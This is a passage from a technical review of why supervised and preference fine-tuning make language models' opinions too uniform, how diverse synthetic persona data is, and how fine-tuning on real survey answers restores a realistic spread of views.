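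Variance alone can make a model too uniform. Suppose people's answers to a question split 70/20/10, and a model copies the frequencies in a random sample of those answers. The model is unbiased because its errors average out over many samples. But a model trained on one answer always repeats it, so its expected collision ratio (the chance that two of its answers match, divided by the chance that two people's answers match) is 1.85. The expected ratio is 1.09 with ten answers and 1.01 with a hundred.

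Bias can raise or lower the ratio. If training has not moved the model far from an even split, the average model might be at 50/30/20. The squared bias is then 0.06 and the alignment term is −0.22, so the ratio is 0.70 if there is no variance. If the average model is at 90/8/2 instead, the squared bias is again 0.06, but the alignment term is +0.22 and the ratio is 1.51. SFT on limited data therefore has no fixed tendency to narrow or widen a model's answers.

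Skobelev and colleagues measured these terms in two artificial languages whose exact next-token probabilities they knew. For each language, they trained 100 small models at each of 100 sample sizes. In one language, the models started from random weights, and their output was too varied at the smallest sample size and too uniform at most of the others. In the other, the models started out favouring common tokens, which should make the alignment term positive. It was positive only between about 2,300 and 21,500 training sequences, and it accounted for at most 31 percent of the excess in the collision ratio. Variance and squared bias accounted for the rest. If large models behave similarly, much of the collapse after a small fine-tuning run may result from noise and might shrink with more data.

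They also prove a limit on how far the two chances of a match can differ:

$$|C(P) - C(Q)| \le \sqrt{KL(P\|Q)}.$$

The proof compares pairs of independent draws. The probability that a pair matches can't differ between two sources by more than the total variation between their pairs. Pinsker's inequality limits that total variation to the square root of half the KL divergence between the pairs. Since a pair has twice the KL divergence of a single draw, the gap in match probability is at most the square root of the single-draw KL divergence. For people at 70/20/10 and a model at 90/8/2, the single-draw KL divergence is 0.168, so the gap can be at most 0.41, and the actual gap is 0.28.

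This guarantee is informative only when the KL divergence, summed over all the tokens in an answer, is below 1, because the gap can never exceed 1. An average of 0.01 per token limits the gap to 0.1 for a one-token answer, but for a 200-token answer the limit is 1.4, which is above the largest possible gap. The divergence also has to be small over the full distribution that the data came from, so a low penalty on memorised training examples is not enough. Even then, a small collision gap doesn't mean that the two distributions are close, as the 10/20/70 model showed.

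When Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned models on real survey answers, the collision ratios did approach 1. With synthetic data, *P* describes the personas' answers, which may differ from human opinion. By the triangle inequality,

$$TV(\text{people}, \text{trained}) \le TV(\text{people}, \text{synthetic}) + TV(\text{synthetic}, \text{trained}),$$

and fine-tuning can shrink only the last term. If the personas' answers split 90/8/2, the ideal learner has a collision ratio of 1 against its training data and 1.51 against people, and a larger synthetic dataset will only make it match 90/8/2 more precisely. The first term can be large: it was 0.46 for GPT-4o's personas in the experiment by Jang and colleagues, and a model that learned their answers perfectly would be just as far off.

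### Preference training with one pooled reward

Preference training has a different optimum, even when the underlying opinions are the same. Suppose 60 of 100 personas prefer answer A to answer B, and the developer pools their judgements without recording which persona made them. The standard method gives each answer a score, called its reward, and assumes that

$$\Pr(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}.$$

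This is the Bradley-Terry model. To reproduce the 60 percent, the reward for A must exceed the reward for B by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training then looks for the model *π* that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,KL(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where *π*<sub>ref</sub> is the reference model, usually the model as it was after SFT, and *β* is the weight of a penalty for moving away from it. The optimum is

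$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

DPO has the same optimum under the same assumptions.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) shows that, with two answers, the model's probability of giving each one is proportional to the reference probability times that answer's share of support raised to the power 1/*β*. If A has 60 percent support, the reference model is at 50/50 and *β* is 0.1, the odds in favour of A are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives A 98 percent of the time. With *β* at 1, it gives A 60 percent of the time.

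| People who prefer A | How often the model gives A, *β* = 1 | *β* = 0.1 | *β* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | Almost 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | Almost 100% |

Slocum and colleagues put typical values of *β* between 0.01 and 0.1. At those values, a response preferred by even a modest majority can make up nearly all of the model's answers. Training runs may stop well before the optimum, so the measured compression under DPO can be smaller.

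Setting *β* to 1 does not always solve the problem. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the match also requires a reference model that gives every answer equal probability. A developer who runs SFT first will not have one. If SFT worked perfectly, the reference model is already at 60/40, and preference training on the same opinions counts the majority twice and moves the model to 69/31. If the reference model gives A only 20 percent of the time, preference training raises that to 27 percent. With a very small penalty, the reference matters much less, and the model nearly always gives A.

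GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this kind of mode collapse follows from the objective itself, though researchers often blame poor exploration or a faulty optimiser. Small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, so a weak penalty leaves effectively one answer. When two answers have equal rewards, training keeps their relative probabilities as they were in the reference model, whatever the value of *β*. So if people are evenly divided between two answers but the reference model favours one 95 to 5, the trained model will too. GX-Chen and colleagues also show that reversing the direction of the KL penalty, a common suggestion, doesn't reliably help. Xiao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a wider family of penalties.

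*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to contradict this with a proof that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, but the proof's guarantee has little value for pluralism. The proof starts from the same formula for the optimum and correctly shows that every answer keeps a probability above zero if the reference model gave it one. But with 60 percent support for A and *β* at 0.01, the probability of B is about 1 in 400 quadrillion, so nobody who samples the model will ever see B.

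The ideal learner may be too optimistic a case. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model that can't represent the optimal distribution and instead learns the nearest one it can represent. When *β* is small, a slightly higher average reward outweighs any loss of variety, so training favors a narrow model that nearly always gives acceptable answers over a broad one that makes a few more mistakes. This is a qualitative prediction about the direction in which training will tend to move.

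More data would not eliminate the collision gap after preference training. Skobelev and colleagues divide the gap into a part due to imperfect fitting and a part due to the objective, and only the first can shrink as the data grow. In the 60/40 example, the part due to the objective is 0.45, which corresponds to a collision ratio of 1.86 for a model that has learned perfectly.

### How a compromise can win

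Pooled preference training exaggerates the majority view when there are only two answers, but with three it can favour an answer that few people would choose first. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that when preferences depend on hidden context, a pooled Bradley-Terry reward ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule. Hidden context is anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the training data, such as a deleted persona.

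To find an answer's Borda count, take each other answer in turn, find the share of people who prefer the first answer to it, and add up the shares. (Siththaranjan and colleagues divide the total by the number of answers, which doesn't affect the order.) Suppose A is "the children", B is "the state" and C is "they should share the burden", and that people rank them as follows:

- 45 percent rank them A, C, B.
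- 35 percent rank them B, C, A.
- 20 percent rank C first and split evenly on whether A or B comes second.

C beats A by 55 to 45 and B by 65 to 35, so it has 1.2 points. A beats B by 55 to 45 and has 1.0 points, and B has 0.8. C, the compromise, ranks highest even though it is the first choice of the fewest people.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) proves why the reward follows this order. At the best fit, the reward predicts each answer's total wins exactly. Predicted wins rise with the reward, so the answer with the most Borda points must have the highest reward. In this example, the fitted rewards are about 0.27 for C, 0 for A and −0.27 for B. The table compares the resulting models with one that learned people's first choices through SFT. The reference model gives all three answers equal probability.

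| Ideal learner | The children | The state | Share the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on first choices | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Preference training, *β* = 1 | 33% | 25% | 43% |
| Preference training, *β* = 0.1 | 6% | 0.4% | 93% |

Preference training can therefore produce the blending model in a way that SFT can't. Even with *β* at 1, the compromise more than doubles its share. Halpern, Micha and colleagues say the Borda rule favours broadly acceptable answers, and they note the old criticism that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones. But a compromise can win only if it is among the answers that the personas compare and the opposing camps find it tolerable. If the first two groups in the example ranked C last, A would win with 1.35 points to C's 0.4.

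The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random and a reward that can take any value for any answer. When pairs are not uniform, the result depends on which answers the developer chooses to compare. Suppose 55 percent of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 45 percent rank them B, C, A. If all three are equally common in the comparisons, B wins with 1.45 points to A's 1.10, although a majority ranks A first. If the developer adds paraphrases of A and B until C makes up less than a tenth of the pool, A wins, even though people's preferences haven't changed. A language model that writes the candidate answers could easily produce many versions of one view and few of another.

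Some developers replace each set of judgements with the majority's verdict before training. Halpern, Micha and colleagues show that this changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the last example, A would win whatever the mix of candidates. In the elderly-care example, the compromise would still win because it beats both others. The size of the minority would no longer affect the result.

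Pooled comparisons also don't show how many people hold each view. Consider a second population, in which 35 percent rank the answers A, B, C, 10 percent A, C, B, 10 percent C, A, B, and 45 percent C, B, A. Every head-to-head contest has the same result as in the elderly-care example. But 55 percent of this population put the compromise first, compared with 20 percent in that example, and nobody puts the state first, compared with 35 percent. No method can distinguish the two populations using pooled pairs alone, no matter how many pairs it is given.

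### What the theory suggests instead

One group of remedies changes the penalty. Slocum and colleagues divide it into two parts, one that rewards variety with weight *α* and one that keeps the model close to the reference with weight *β*. For two answers, the optimum becomes

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,p(y)^{1/\alpha},$$

where *p(y)* is the share of people who prefer *y*. With *α* at 1 and *β* at 0.1, a 60 percent majority gets 60 percent of the answers if the reference model is even, and still gets 57 percent if the reference model gave that view only 20 percent. In their experiments, the best trade-off between variety and quality lay somewhere between this setting and standard training. Xiao and colleagues derive a similar reward for variety. Applied to all possible text, it led one small model to produce gibberish, so they restricted it to responses that the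 reference model considers reasonably likely.

These methods make the model follow the reward's probabilities more closely, but they don't change how the reward combines people's judgements. In the elderly-care example, a pooled reward with *α* at 1 and an even reference model still produces the compromise 43 percent of the time. GX-Chen and colleagues instead raise the reward of good answers that are rare in the reference model until all good answers are equally likely. This would recover lost views, but it would give each of the three original views a third of the answers even when people are split 70/20/10 among them.

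Instead of pooling judgments into a single score, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to give each answer a range of scores, so that a wide range signals disagreement. They tested this on a dataset in which some people judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the method, the response explained 89 and 77 percent of the variation in scores when they trained on each half separately, but only 53 percent when they combined them. The method can detect that the response alone doesn't explain the scores, but it doesn't identify which people disagree.

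With persona data, the developer already knows which persona made each judgement and can include that persona in the prompt. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) does this for DPO. Its objective also accepts a probability that one answer is better, such as 0.6, instead of a definite choice. Including the persona stops one group's preferences from overriding another's, but it doesn't remove the exponent. If a persona stands for many people who are split 60/40, an ideal learner with *β* at 0.1 and a reference model that gives both answers equal probability will still give that persona's majority view 98 percent of the time. As with SFT, the objective doesn't settle what the model answers by default, when the prompt has no persona.

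Learning a separate reward function for every persona would require a lot of data. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) needs less because it learns a small set of shared reward functions and gives each annotator their own weights on them. The same method could treat each persona as an annotator, so two personas who both value family duty would share much of their reward and differ only in the weights.

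*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses a mixture of reward functions without recording who made each judgement. It aims for a set of weighted functions where, for any pair of answers, the total weight of the functions that score one answer higher matches the share of people who prefer that answer. The paper proves that a small set gives a good approximation, because the number of functions needed grows only in proportion to 1/*ε*, where *ε* is the average squared error. The method then trains a separate model on each function.

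This arrangement makes collapse within each model much less harmful. If one model always answers A and another always answers B, software that picks the first 60 percent of the time will produce a 60/40 split. The same set could serve steerable pluralism by letting the user choose a model, or Overton pluralism by showing all the models' answers together. But because different populations can produce the same pairwise results, a set learned from pooled pairwise comparisons may match every result and still get people's first choices wrong. Persona labels remove that ambiguity, though the developer still needs survey data to decide how often to pick each model.

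## How much spread the synthetic data contains

Fine-tuning can at best reproduce the spread of views in its training data, so the spread in the persona answers limits the spread in a model trained on them. Researchers can measure the spread in the answers before training a model, and several have. They usually report the result as "diversity", a word that covers at least three properties.

Persona answers can vary in wording without varying in opinion. If a hundred personas answer the question about elderly parents and all say the children should provide the care, they share one opinion, even if a farmer talks about the harvest and a lawyer talks about contracts. If a third of the answers favour each of the three views, opinions vary, but not in the way they do in a country split 70/20/10. To vary as human opinions do, the data needs the right share of answers for each view, the right people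 holding each view, and opinions that fit together within each person as real people's do. If every supporter of state care also takes the same side on gun control and immigration, the data could have correct shares on every question and still not describe a real population.

### Varied wording

*Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) first compares the wording of two sets of prompts that models wrote for PersonaHub personas with that of two sets written by people. One of its five measures is the compression ratio, which is how many times smaller a text becomes when software compresses it. Repetitive text compresses more, so a lower ratio means more varied wording. The human sets had ratios of 2.47 and 2.58, and the persona-based sets had 2.84 and 3.20. Both persona-based sets were also more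 repetitive than both human sets on the other four measures.

They then had Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 answer 100 creative-writing prompts with no persona, with each of 100 PersonaHub personas, and with a shortened version of each persona. For example, a PR manager who knows about press releases for influencers became "a PR manager". In some runs, the prompt also set a length limit based on a human answer to the same prompt. The human answers had a compression ratio of 2.51.

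| Compression ratio of the answers | Llama | Llama, length limit | DeepSeek | DeepSeek, length limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 2.77 | 2.57 | 2.36 | 2.29 |
| Short persona | 2.71 | 2.51 | 2.30 | 2.24 |
| Full persona | 2.71 | 2.51 | 2.27 | 2.20 |

Personas made the wording a little more varied, and adding detail to them made almost no further difference. For Llama, the length limit had about three times the effect of the persona. A fifth measure, which is meant to score similarity in meaning, showed no benefit from personas in either model.

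These scores are weak evidence of disagreement on a fixed question, because each one covers answers to 100 different prompts, with a different persona for each, and much of the variety comes from the prompts. Kambhatla and colleagues also compared DeepSeek's answers to the same prompt with short and full personas. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 when a model represents two texts as having the same meaning, was 0.79. Similarity tended to be higher for longer prompts, and the researchers suggest that detailed instructions override the persona. They leave properly measuring how much the meaning varies to future work.

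### Varied opinions

Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, tried to separate opinions from the words around them. The experiment used 100 questions that real users had put to chatbots, on subjects such as religion, gender politics and economic systems. Seven models answered each question as 20 personas, at four levels of detail:

- an occupation, in one sentence
- a name, age, race, gender, occupation and location
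- the same with education, income, religion, politics and similar facts, about 60 words in all
- the same with a biography of about 150 words

For comparison, each model also answered 20 times with no persona. Another model extracted every statement that someone could agree or disagree with, leaving out plain facts, practical instructions and descriptions of the persona. Yao converted each statement into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and calculated the average cosine distance between all pairs.

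| Average distance between opinions | No persona | Occupation | Demographics | 60 words | Biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.598 | 0.666 | 0.685 | 0.676 | 0.702 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.577 | 0.610 | 0.580 | 0.589 | 0.597 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.629 | 0.713 | 0.694 | 0.701 | 0.722 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.623 | 0.708 | 0.683 | 0.686 | 0.705 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.535 | 0.576 | 0.595 | 0.597 | 0.616 |
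| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.626 | 0.654 | 0.651 | 0.658 | 0.665 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.607 | 0.683 | 0.676 | 0.681 | 0.695 |

One sentence about an occupation produced between 51 and 90 percent of the total gain in spread in five models. In GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5, it produced more spread than the full biography. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 without a persona added at most 0.004, while the occupation sentence added at least 0.028.

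Demographic details reduced the spread in several models, and Yao suggests that they may trigger stereotypes. But the occupation prompt, unlike the longer prompts, included an instruction to respond from that perspective, which may account for some of its advantage.

Models with a biography expressed fewer opinions per question than models without a persona, an average of 204 compared with 338. But when Yao sampled equal numbers of opinions from each, the models with a biography produced 13 to 61 percent more clusters of similar opinions, so longer answers do not explain the gain from personas.

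Yao also concludes that adding personas widens the range of opinions more than lengthening them does, but the evidence is mixed. To test the effect of adding personas, Yao divided the 20 biographies into groups of five and found that 59 to 82 percent of one group's opinion clusters had no close match in another group. To test the effect of lengthening them, Yao compared the demographic and biographical versions of all 20 personas, and the figure was 45 to 72 percent in the same six models. But five personas express far fewer opinions than 20, which makes a match less likely whatever the personas are. A second measure estimates how many distinct opinions are gained by merging two sets. By that measure, adding personas gained slightly less than lengthening them in all six models, although the size of the sets affects this comparison too. Yao's appendix describes the two effects as on par.

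A large distance between two opinions also doesn't mean that they conflict. One question was why some men are uncomfortable with assertive women. Without a persona, DeepSeek wrote about socialisation and insecurity in general terms. With a biography, it mentioned girls who speak up in class and get called bossy. The second answer makes a new point but is compatible with the first. Another question was what is wrong with capitalism, so the answers could vary widely without anyone defending it. Yao measured the range of points that personas make. This is closer to measuring varied opinion than a compression ratio is, but it still includes differences in emphasis and framing. Yao also notes that the measure doesn't show whether each view is as common in the generated answers as it is among people.

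Extra detail had a much larger effect inside the models. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) started with personas that had only an age and a gender, then added education, decision style and background one at a time. Each persona answered the same questions on topics such as advertising, web design and lifestyle. They averaged the model's final-layer activations, the numbers it computes just before it chooses each token, and measured how far apart the personas were.

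In an instruction-tuned version of Qwen-72B, the average distance fell from 14.4 to 7.6 when Bhattacharyya and colleagues added education, and to 5.9 with all the attributes. With all the attributes, it fell by 54 to 59 percent in the three instruction-tuned models and by 23 to 35 percent in their base versions. Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning makes the problem worse, but the tuned and base models ended at similar distances (5.9 and 6.0 for Qwen-72B). The distance fell more in the tuned models because it started higher.

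PersonaHub's descriptions were also closer together than the age-and-gender personas, with a distance of 6.8 in the tuned Qwen-72B. Length alone doesn't explain this, because when Bhattacharyya and colleagues expressed the same attributes in 12 to 2,050 tokens, the distance varied between 9.9 and 15.4 with no steady decline as length increased.

Activations reflect subject, style and stance together, so these distances don't directly measure wording or opinion. Two personas with similar activations could still answer a survey question in opposite ways. The result is therefore compatible with Yao's finding that biographies slightly increased the spread of opinions in the text.

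Synthetic personas don't have to cover a narrow range. For *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind searched for programs that write more varied sets of personas. They used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly edits a program and keeps the versions that score best. Each program wrote 25 personas for a given subject, and a model answered a questionnaire as each persona, using five-point scales. The questionnaire typically covered two or three attitudes or traits. A persona's average answer for each one gave its position along one dimension of a space, and programs scored well if their personas spread across that space.

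The best program's personas covered 82 percent of the space on ten questionnaires that the search had not used. The best of four alternatives covered 73 percent, and the worst covered 44 percent. Varied wording could not raise these scores because the answers were positions on fixed scales.

Filling the space gives rare positions about as much room as common ones, so the data usually won't have realistic proportions. On elderly care, the ideal set would give each of the three views a third of the answers, regardless of how many people hold each one. Paglieri and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the real shares can resample a wide set to match them.

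### Variation like people's

Synthetic respondents often reproduce the average of human answers but not their spread. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites earlier work in which synthetic samples matched human averages but varied too little, and other work in which models understated the differences among people in the same identity group.

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) compares how opinions are related in simulated personas and in real people, using three model families and three surveys. Personas' opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as real people's. Party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in personas' answers as it did among real people, and personas from the same party were too similar to one another. Political scientists have long found that most people form opinions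 issue by issue and that only the politically engaged are consistently ideological, but the personas of ordinary voters were consistently ideological too.

An overall survey result can hide this error, just as it can hide swapped group preferences. Suppose a country has two parties of equal size, and 60 percent of one and 40 percent of the other favour state care. Among the personas, those figures might be 75 and 25 percent. Overall support is 50 percent in both cases, but party explains 4 percent of the variation among the people and 25 percent among the personas. A model trained on this data to answer as a party member would overstate the difference between the parties.

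Making the answers more random would not fix the problem, because real people usually give the same answer when asked again, and the variety in a population comes from lasting differences between them. Random answers could bring the distribution of responses to one question closer to the survey's while making each persona less like a real person.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested whether models reproduce the disagreements between real groups. They defined groups by up to four traits, such as education, income and religion, and used real responses to find pairs of groups that disagreed strongly. They then had models answer as each group and correlated the distance between the groups' real responses with the distance between their simulated ones. A correlation of 1 would mean that simulated disagreement rose exactly in line with real disagreement.

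| Task | Models tested | Highest correlation | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political and social opinions (OpinionQA) | 6 | 0.30 | −0.26 |
| Moral dilemmas about whom to save (Moral Machine) | 6 | 0.09 | −0.30 |
| Ratings of how appealing websites look | 4 | 0.10 | −0.37 |

Eleven of the 16 correlations were negative. Bhattacharyya and colleagues interpret this as flattening, where groups that differ in reality give similar answers in simulation. The correlations alone don't establish this, because a model that exaggerated every difference would also score badly if it exaggerated the wrong ones most, and *Latent-Predisposition Personas* found that differences between parties were exaggerated. Restricting the test to pairs that disagree strongly also reduces the variation, which tends to pull correlations towards zero. That could explain some of the weak correlations but not, by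 itself, the negative ones. The test does give reason to doubt that persona labels make simulated groups disagree most where real groups do, which matters most for steerable pluralism.

Paglieri and colleagues report the most favourable comparison with people. They gave the Big Five Inventory, a standard personality questionnaire, to 100 personas from each method and compared the answers with those of 1,000 real people. The search had not scored personas on this questionnaire, but the model that wrote the training questionnaires had followed it as one of four examples.

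| Source of the 100 personas | Share of the human range covered | KL divergence from people |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved program | 62.9% | 0.99 |
| Program rewritten by Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.1% | 2.16 |
| Nemotron Personas, based on US demographic statistics | 51.5% | 3.00 |
| Standard generator in DeepMind's Concordia library | 44.0% | 3.73 |
| Names only | 28.1% | 5.03 |

The evolved program came closest to people on both measures, even though the search had rewarded only breadth. Almost all of its personas (98 percent) stayed within the human range. Personas from the other methods clustered around agreeable answers, so spreading them out also made them more realistic. Real people who were not in the comparison sample still covered considerably more of the range than the evolved personas did, at 91.1 percent by the same method. The test measures personality traits such as extraversion, and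 two equally extraverted people can disagree about who should look after their parents.

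## Fine-tuning on answers from real people

If a model trained on persona answers is too uniform, either the answers lacked variety or training removed it. Survey answers from real people contain the population's range of views, so if a model trained on enough of them is still too uniform, the training is the cause. Results from training on real answers also give a rough upper limit on how well synthetic data can work, because a model is unlikely to learn more about public opinion from invented respondents than from real ones.

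### Matching how often people agree

Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, each separately on three surveys. The General Social Survey (GSS) supplied 376 questions and about 74,000 respondents. The American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey of US voters, supplied 44 questions and about 70,000 respondents, and the World Values Survey (WVS) supplied 53 questions and about 32,000 respondents in 22 countries. They trained with LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that freezes the original model and adjusts a small set of added weights, here less than 1 percent of the total.

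Each training example was one respondent's answer to one question. The prompt described the respondent's demographic group as a persona, listed the answer options and asked for a single letter. For the GSS, the persona consisted of a decade, age bracket, sex, race, region and level of education. The format is the same as persona data with the persona kept in the prompt, except that a real person chose the letter. Because many respondents share a description, the same prompt appears with different answers, and the model can learn how the group's answers are distributed.

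They tested the models on every combination of question and group with at least 60 respondents, between 8,000 and 18,300 combinations per survey. For each combination, they calculated the collision ratio from the model's probabilities for the option letters. The table gives the median ratio before training, the highest median at any training size, and the median after training on all the data.

| Model | GSS: before / highest / all data | ANES: before / highest / all data | WVS: before / highest / all data |
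|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 / 1.95 / 1.00 | 2.05 / 1.95 / 0.99 | 2.42 / 1.92 / 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 / 2.19 / 1.01 | 2.53 / 2.43 / 1.01 | 2.92 / 2.72 / 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61 / 1.18 / 1.00 | 1.77 / 1.97 / 1.01 | 2.02 / 1.76 / 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99 / 2.22 / 0.99 | 1.10 / 1.34 / 1.01 | 1.04 / 1.39 / 1.02 |

Three models started with ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, so they had about a third to two-thirds of people's effective number of choices. Beyond about 3,000 examples, all twelve medians stayed within 10 percent of 1. A modest amount of SFT data can therefore undo a severe collapse, at least in how often answers match.

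Qwen3.5 2B behaved differently. Its spread was already close to people's, and a small amount of training made it much too uniform, but more data reversed this. On the GSS its ratio reached 2.22. This fits the theoretical prediction that noise from small samples makes models more uniform, although confirming the cause would take repeated training runs. Training on only a small set of answers could make a model worse if its spread is already close to people's.

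Matching people's level of agreement took far less data than matching their opinions. Three thousand examples is only about eight answers per GSS question, spread over 2,512 demographic groups, so the training data had no answers for most combinations of question and group. The model had probably learned how divided people usually are on such questions, and much less about what each group thinks. Total variation, which does depend on which answers people give, fell almost steadily as the data grew. With the full sets of 1.5 to 4.7 million examples, its median was between 0.06 and 0.11, down from between 0.32 and 0.76.

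These comparisons include the respondents whose answers were in the training data. When compared only with people left out of both training and validation, the models had median collision ratios of 1.03 to 1.08 and a median total variation of 0.19 to 0.28. Some of that extra distance is noise, because this test accepted groups with as few as five answers, too few to resemble any distribution closely. The comparisons also use unweighted counts, so they describe the survey's respondents, who may differ from the wider population. Skobelev and colleagues held out people but not questions, so the experiment can't show how a fully trained model answers a question it has never seen.

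### New questions and new groups

Developers who use persona data usually want the spread of views to carry over to questions outside the training set. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, tested whether it does, using real people's answers. Their dataset, SubPOP, covers 22 groups of Americans, each sharing one trait, such as living in the South, voting Republican or earning less than $30,000. Each training example pairs a group and a question with the distribution of that group's answers. Training minimises the KL divergence from that distribution to the model's probabilities for the options. This objective has the same optimum as SFT on individual answers.

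The training set has 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. Suh and colleagues tested the models on OpinionQA, which comes from other rounds of the same panel, and on 133 questions from the GSS, which a different organisation runs. They measured error with the Wasserstein distance. Predicting an even split across the options gives an error of 0.178 on OpinionQA and 0.208 on the GSS. Resampling the human respondents gives about 0.03 on both, which is roughly the best a model could do.

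| Base model | OpinionQA, best prompt | OpinionQA, fine-tuned | GSS, best prompt | GSS, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.194 | 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.175 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |

Fine-tuning cut the error by 32 to 40 percent on OpinionQA and by 34 to 42 percent on the GSS, compared with the best prompt for each model. The paper's abstract gives the largest reduction as 46 percent, but no individual model's result reaches that. For the two Llama 2 models, prompting alone barely beat predicting an even split among the answers. The fine-tuned models' answers were still about three times as far from people's answers as those of a fresh sample of the same people would be, so the models carried over much of what they had learned, but not all of it.

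How well the fine-tuning generalized also depended on the subject. For Llama 2 7B, the error on questions about trust in science fell from 0.159 to 0.053. On questions about guns, which were not the main topic of any training survey, it fell only from 0.191 to 0.145.

A model's average error can fall without the model being steerable, because its answers could be moving closer to everyone's. Suh and colleagues tested for steerability by prompting the model to answer as a person with a particular level of education, then comparing its answers with those of real people at every level. If the model uses the label, its answers should be closest to those of the group in the prompt and further from those of groups with a very different education. Llama 2 7B showed this pattern across six levels of education after fine-tuning but not before, although the training data included only two of the levels.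 The patterns were similar for age, party, race and ideology, but the fine-tuned model poorly predicted the answers of people in the "Other" race category, perhaps because that category combines people with very different backgrounds.

Fine-tuning this model closed between 38 and 54 percent of the gap between prompting and resampled people for each group in the training data, and 43 percent on average for groups outside it. The largest remaining errors were for small religious groups, at 0.160 for Hindus and 0.159 for Muslims, compared with 0.100 for women. But resampling the few Hindu and Muslim respondents gives a distance of 0.08 to 0.09, compared with 0.01 for women, so noise in the survey could account for most of the difference.

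Suh and colleagues also varied how the training data presents a group's opinion, which is the part of their work most relevant to synthetic data.

| Training target for each group (Llama 2 7B) | OpinionQA | GSS |
|---|---|---|
| The group's most common answer only | 0.163 | 0.178 |
| 50 copies of the question, with answers in proportion | 0.110 | 0.130 |
| 100 copies of the question, with answers in proportion | 0.107 | 0.123 |
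| The exact distribution | 0.106 | 0.121 |

Training on separate answers in the right proportions worked almost as well as training on the distribution itself, so developers don't need a special training objective. Training only on each group's most common answer removed most of the benefit, and on OpinionQA the result was only slightly better than the best prompt. Persona data can unintentionally have a similar problem, because a model often gives the same answer each time it responds as a given persona, as GPT-4o did for Jang and colleagues. If the training prompt contains only a broad description, the model will learn to give one answer for everyone who fits it.

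More data helped, but with diminishing returns. A random quarter of the training set produced 72 to 78 percent of the total improvement. Suh and colleagues estimate from the trend that Mistral 7B would need 25 times as much data as they had to bring its error down to 0.07. That is a long way to extrapolate, and an error of 0.07 would still be more than twice the error from resampling people.

They used base models for their main results but also tried the chat version of Llama 2 7B. Before training, the chat model scored 0.308 on OpinionQA, much worse than if it had spread its probability evenly across the answers, because it put nearly all of it on one letter. After training it scored 0.109, almost the same as the base model's 0.106. On the GSS, which is less like the training surveys, the gap was larger, at 0.148 compared with 0.121.

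### Training on many kinds of variation

SubPOP teaches a model about the opinions of particular groups. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen and colleagues tried to teach the more general skill of producing whatever range of answers a description implies, then narrowing that range as the model sees examples. They assembled more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. Many of the tasks consist of one person's answers to a series of questions. Others are lists of interchangeable items, such as baby names, or random outcomes, such as coin flips and card draws. Some of the text is also synthetic, so the data is less purely human than the survey data above.

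The training format works as follows:

1. Pick a task, such as predicting one survey respondent's answers, and write a short description of it.
2. Shuffle that respondent's questions and answers into a random order.
3. Put the description at the start, except in the one sequence in five that omits it. Then add each question, its answer and a marker for the end of the answer.
4. Train the model to predict only the answers and their end markers, and use the rest as context.
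5. Go through the data once.

When the model predicts the first answer, it has only the description and the question, so its best prediction matches the distribution of answers from people who fit that description. By the tenth answer, it has nine others from the same person and can make a narrower prediction. Shuffling the answers makes their order uninformative. For a task such as naming a random country in Asia, this teaches the model to give every country a similar chance, whereas a base model gives higher probability to those that appear more often in its training text. Training on the data only once keeps the model from memorising particular answers instead of learning how common each one is.

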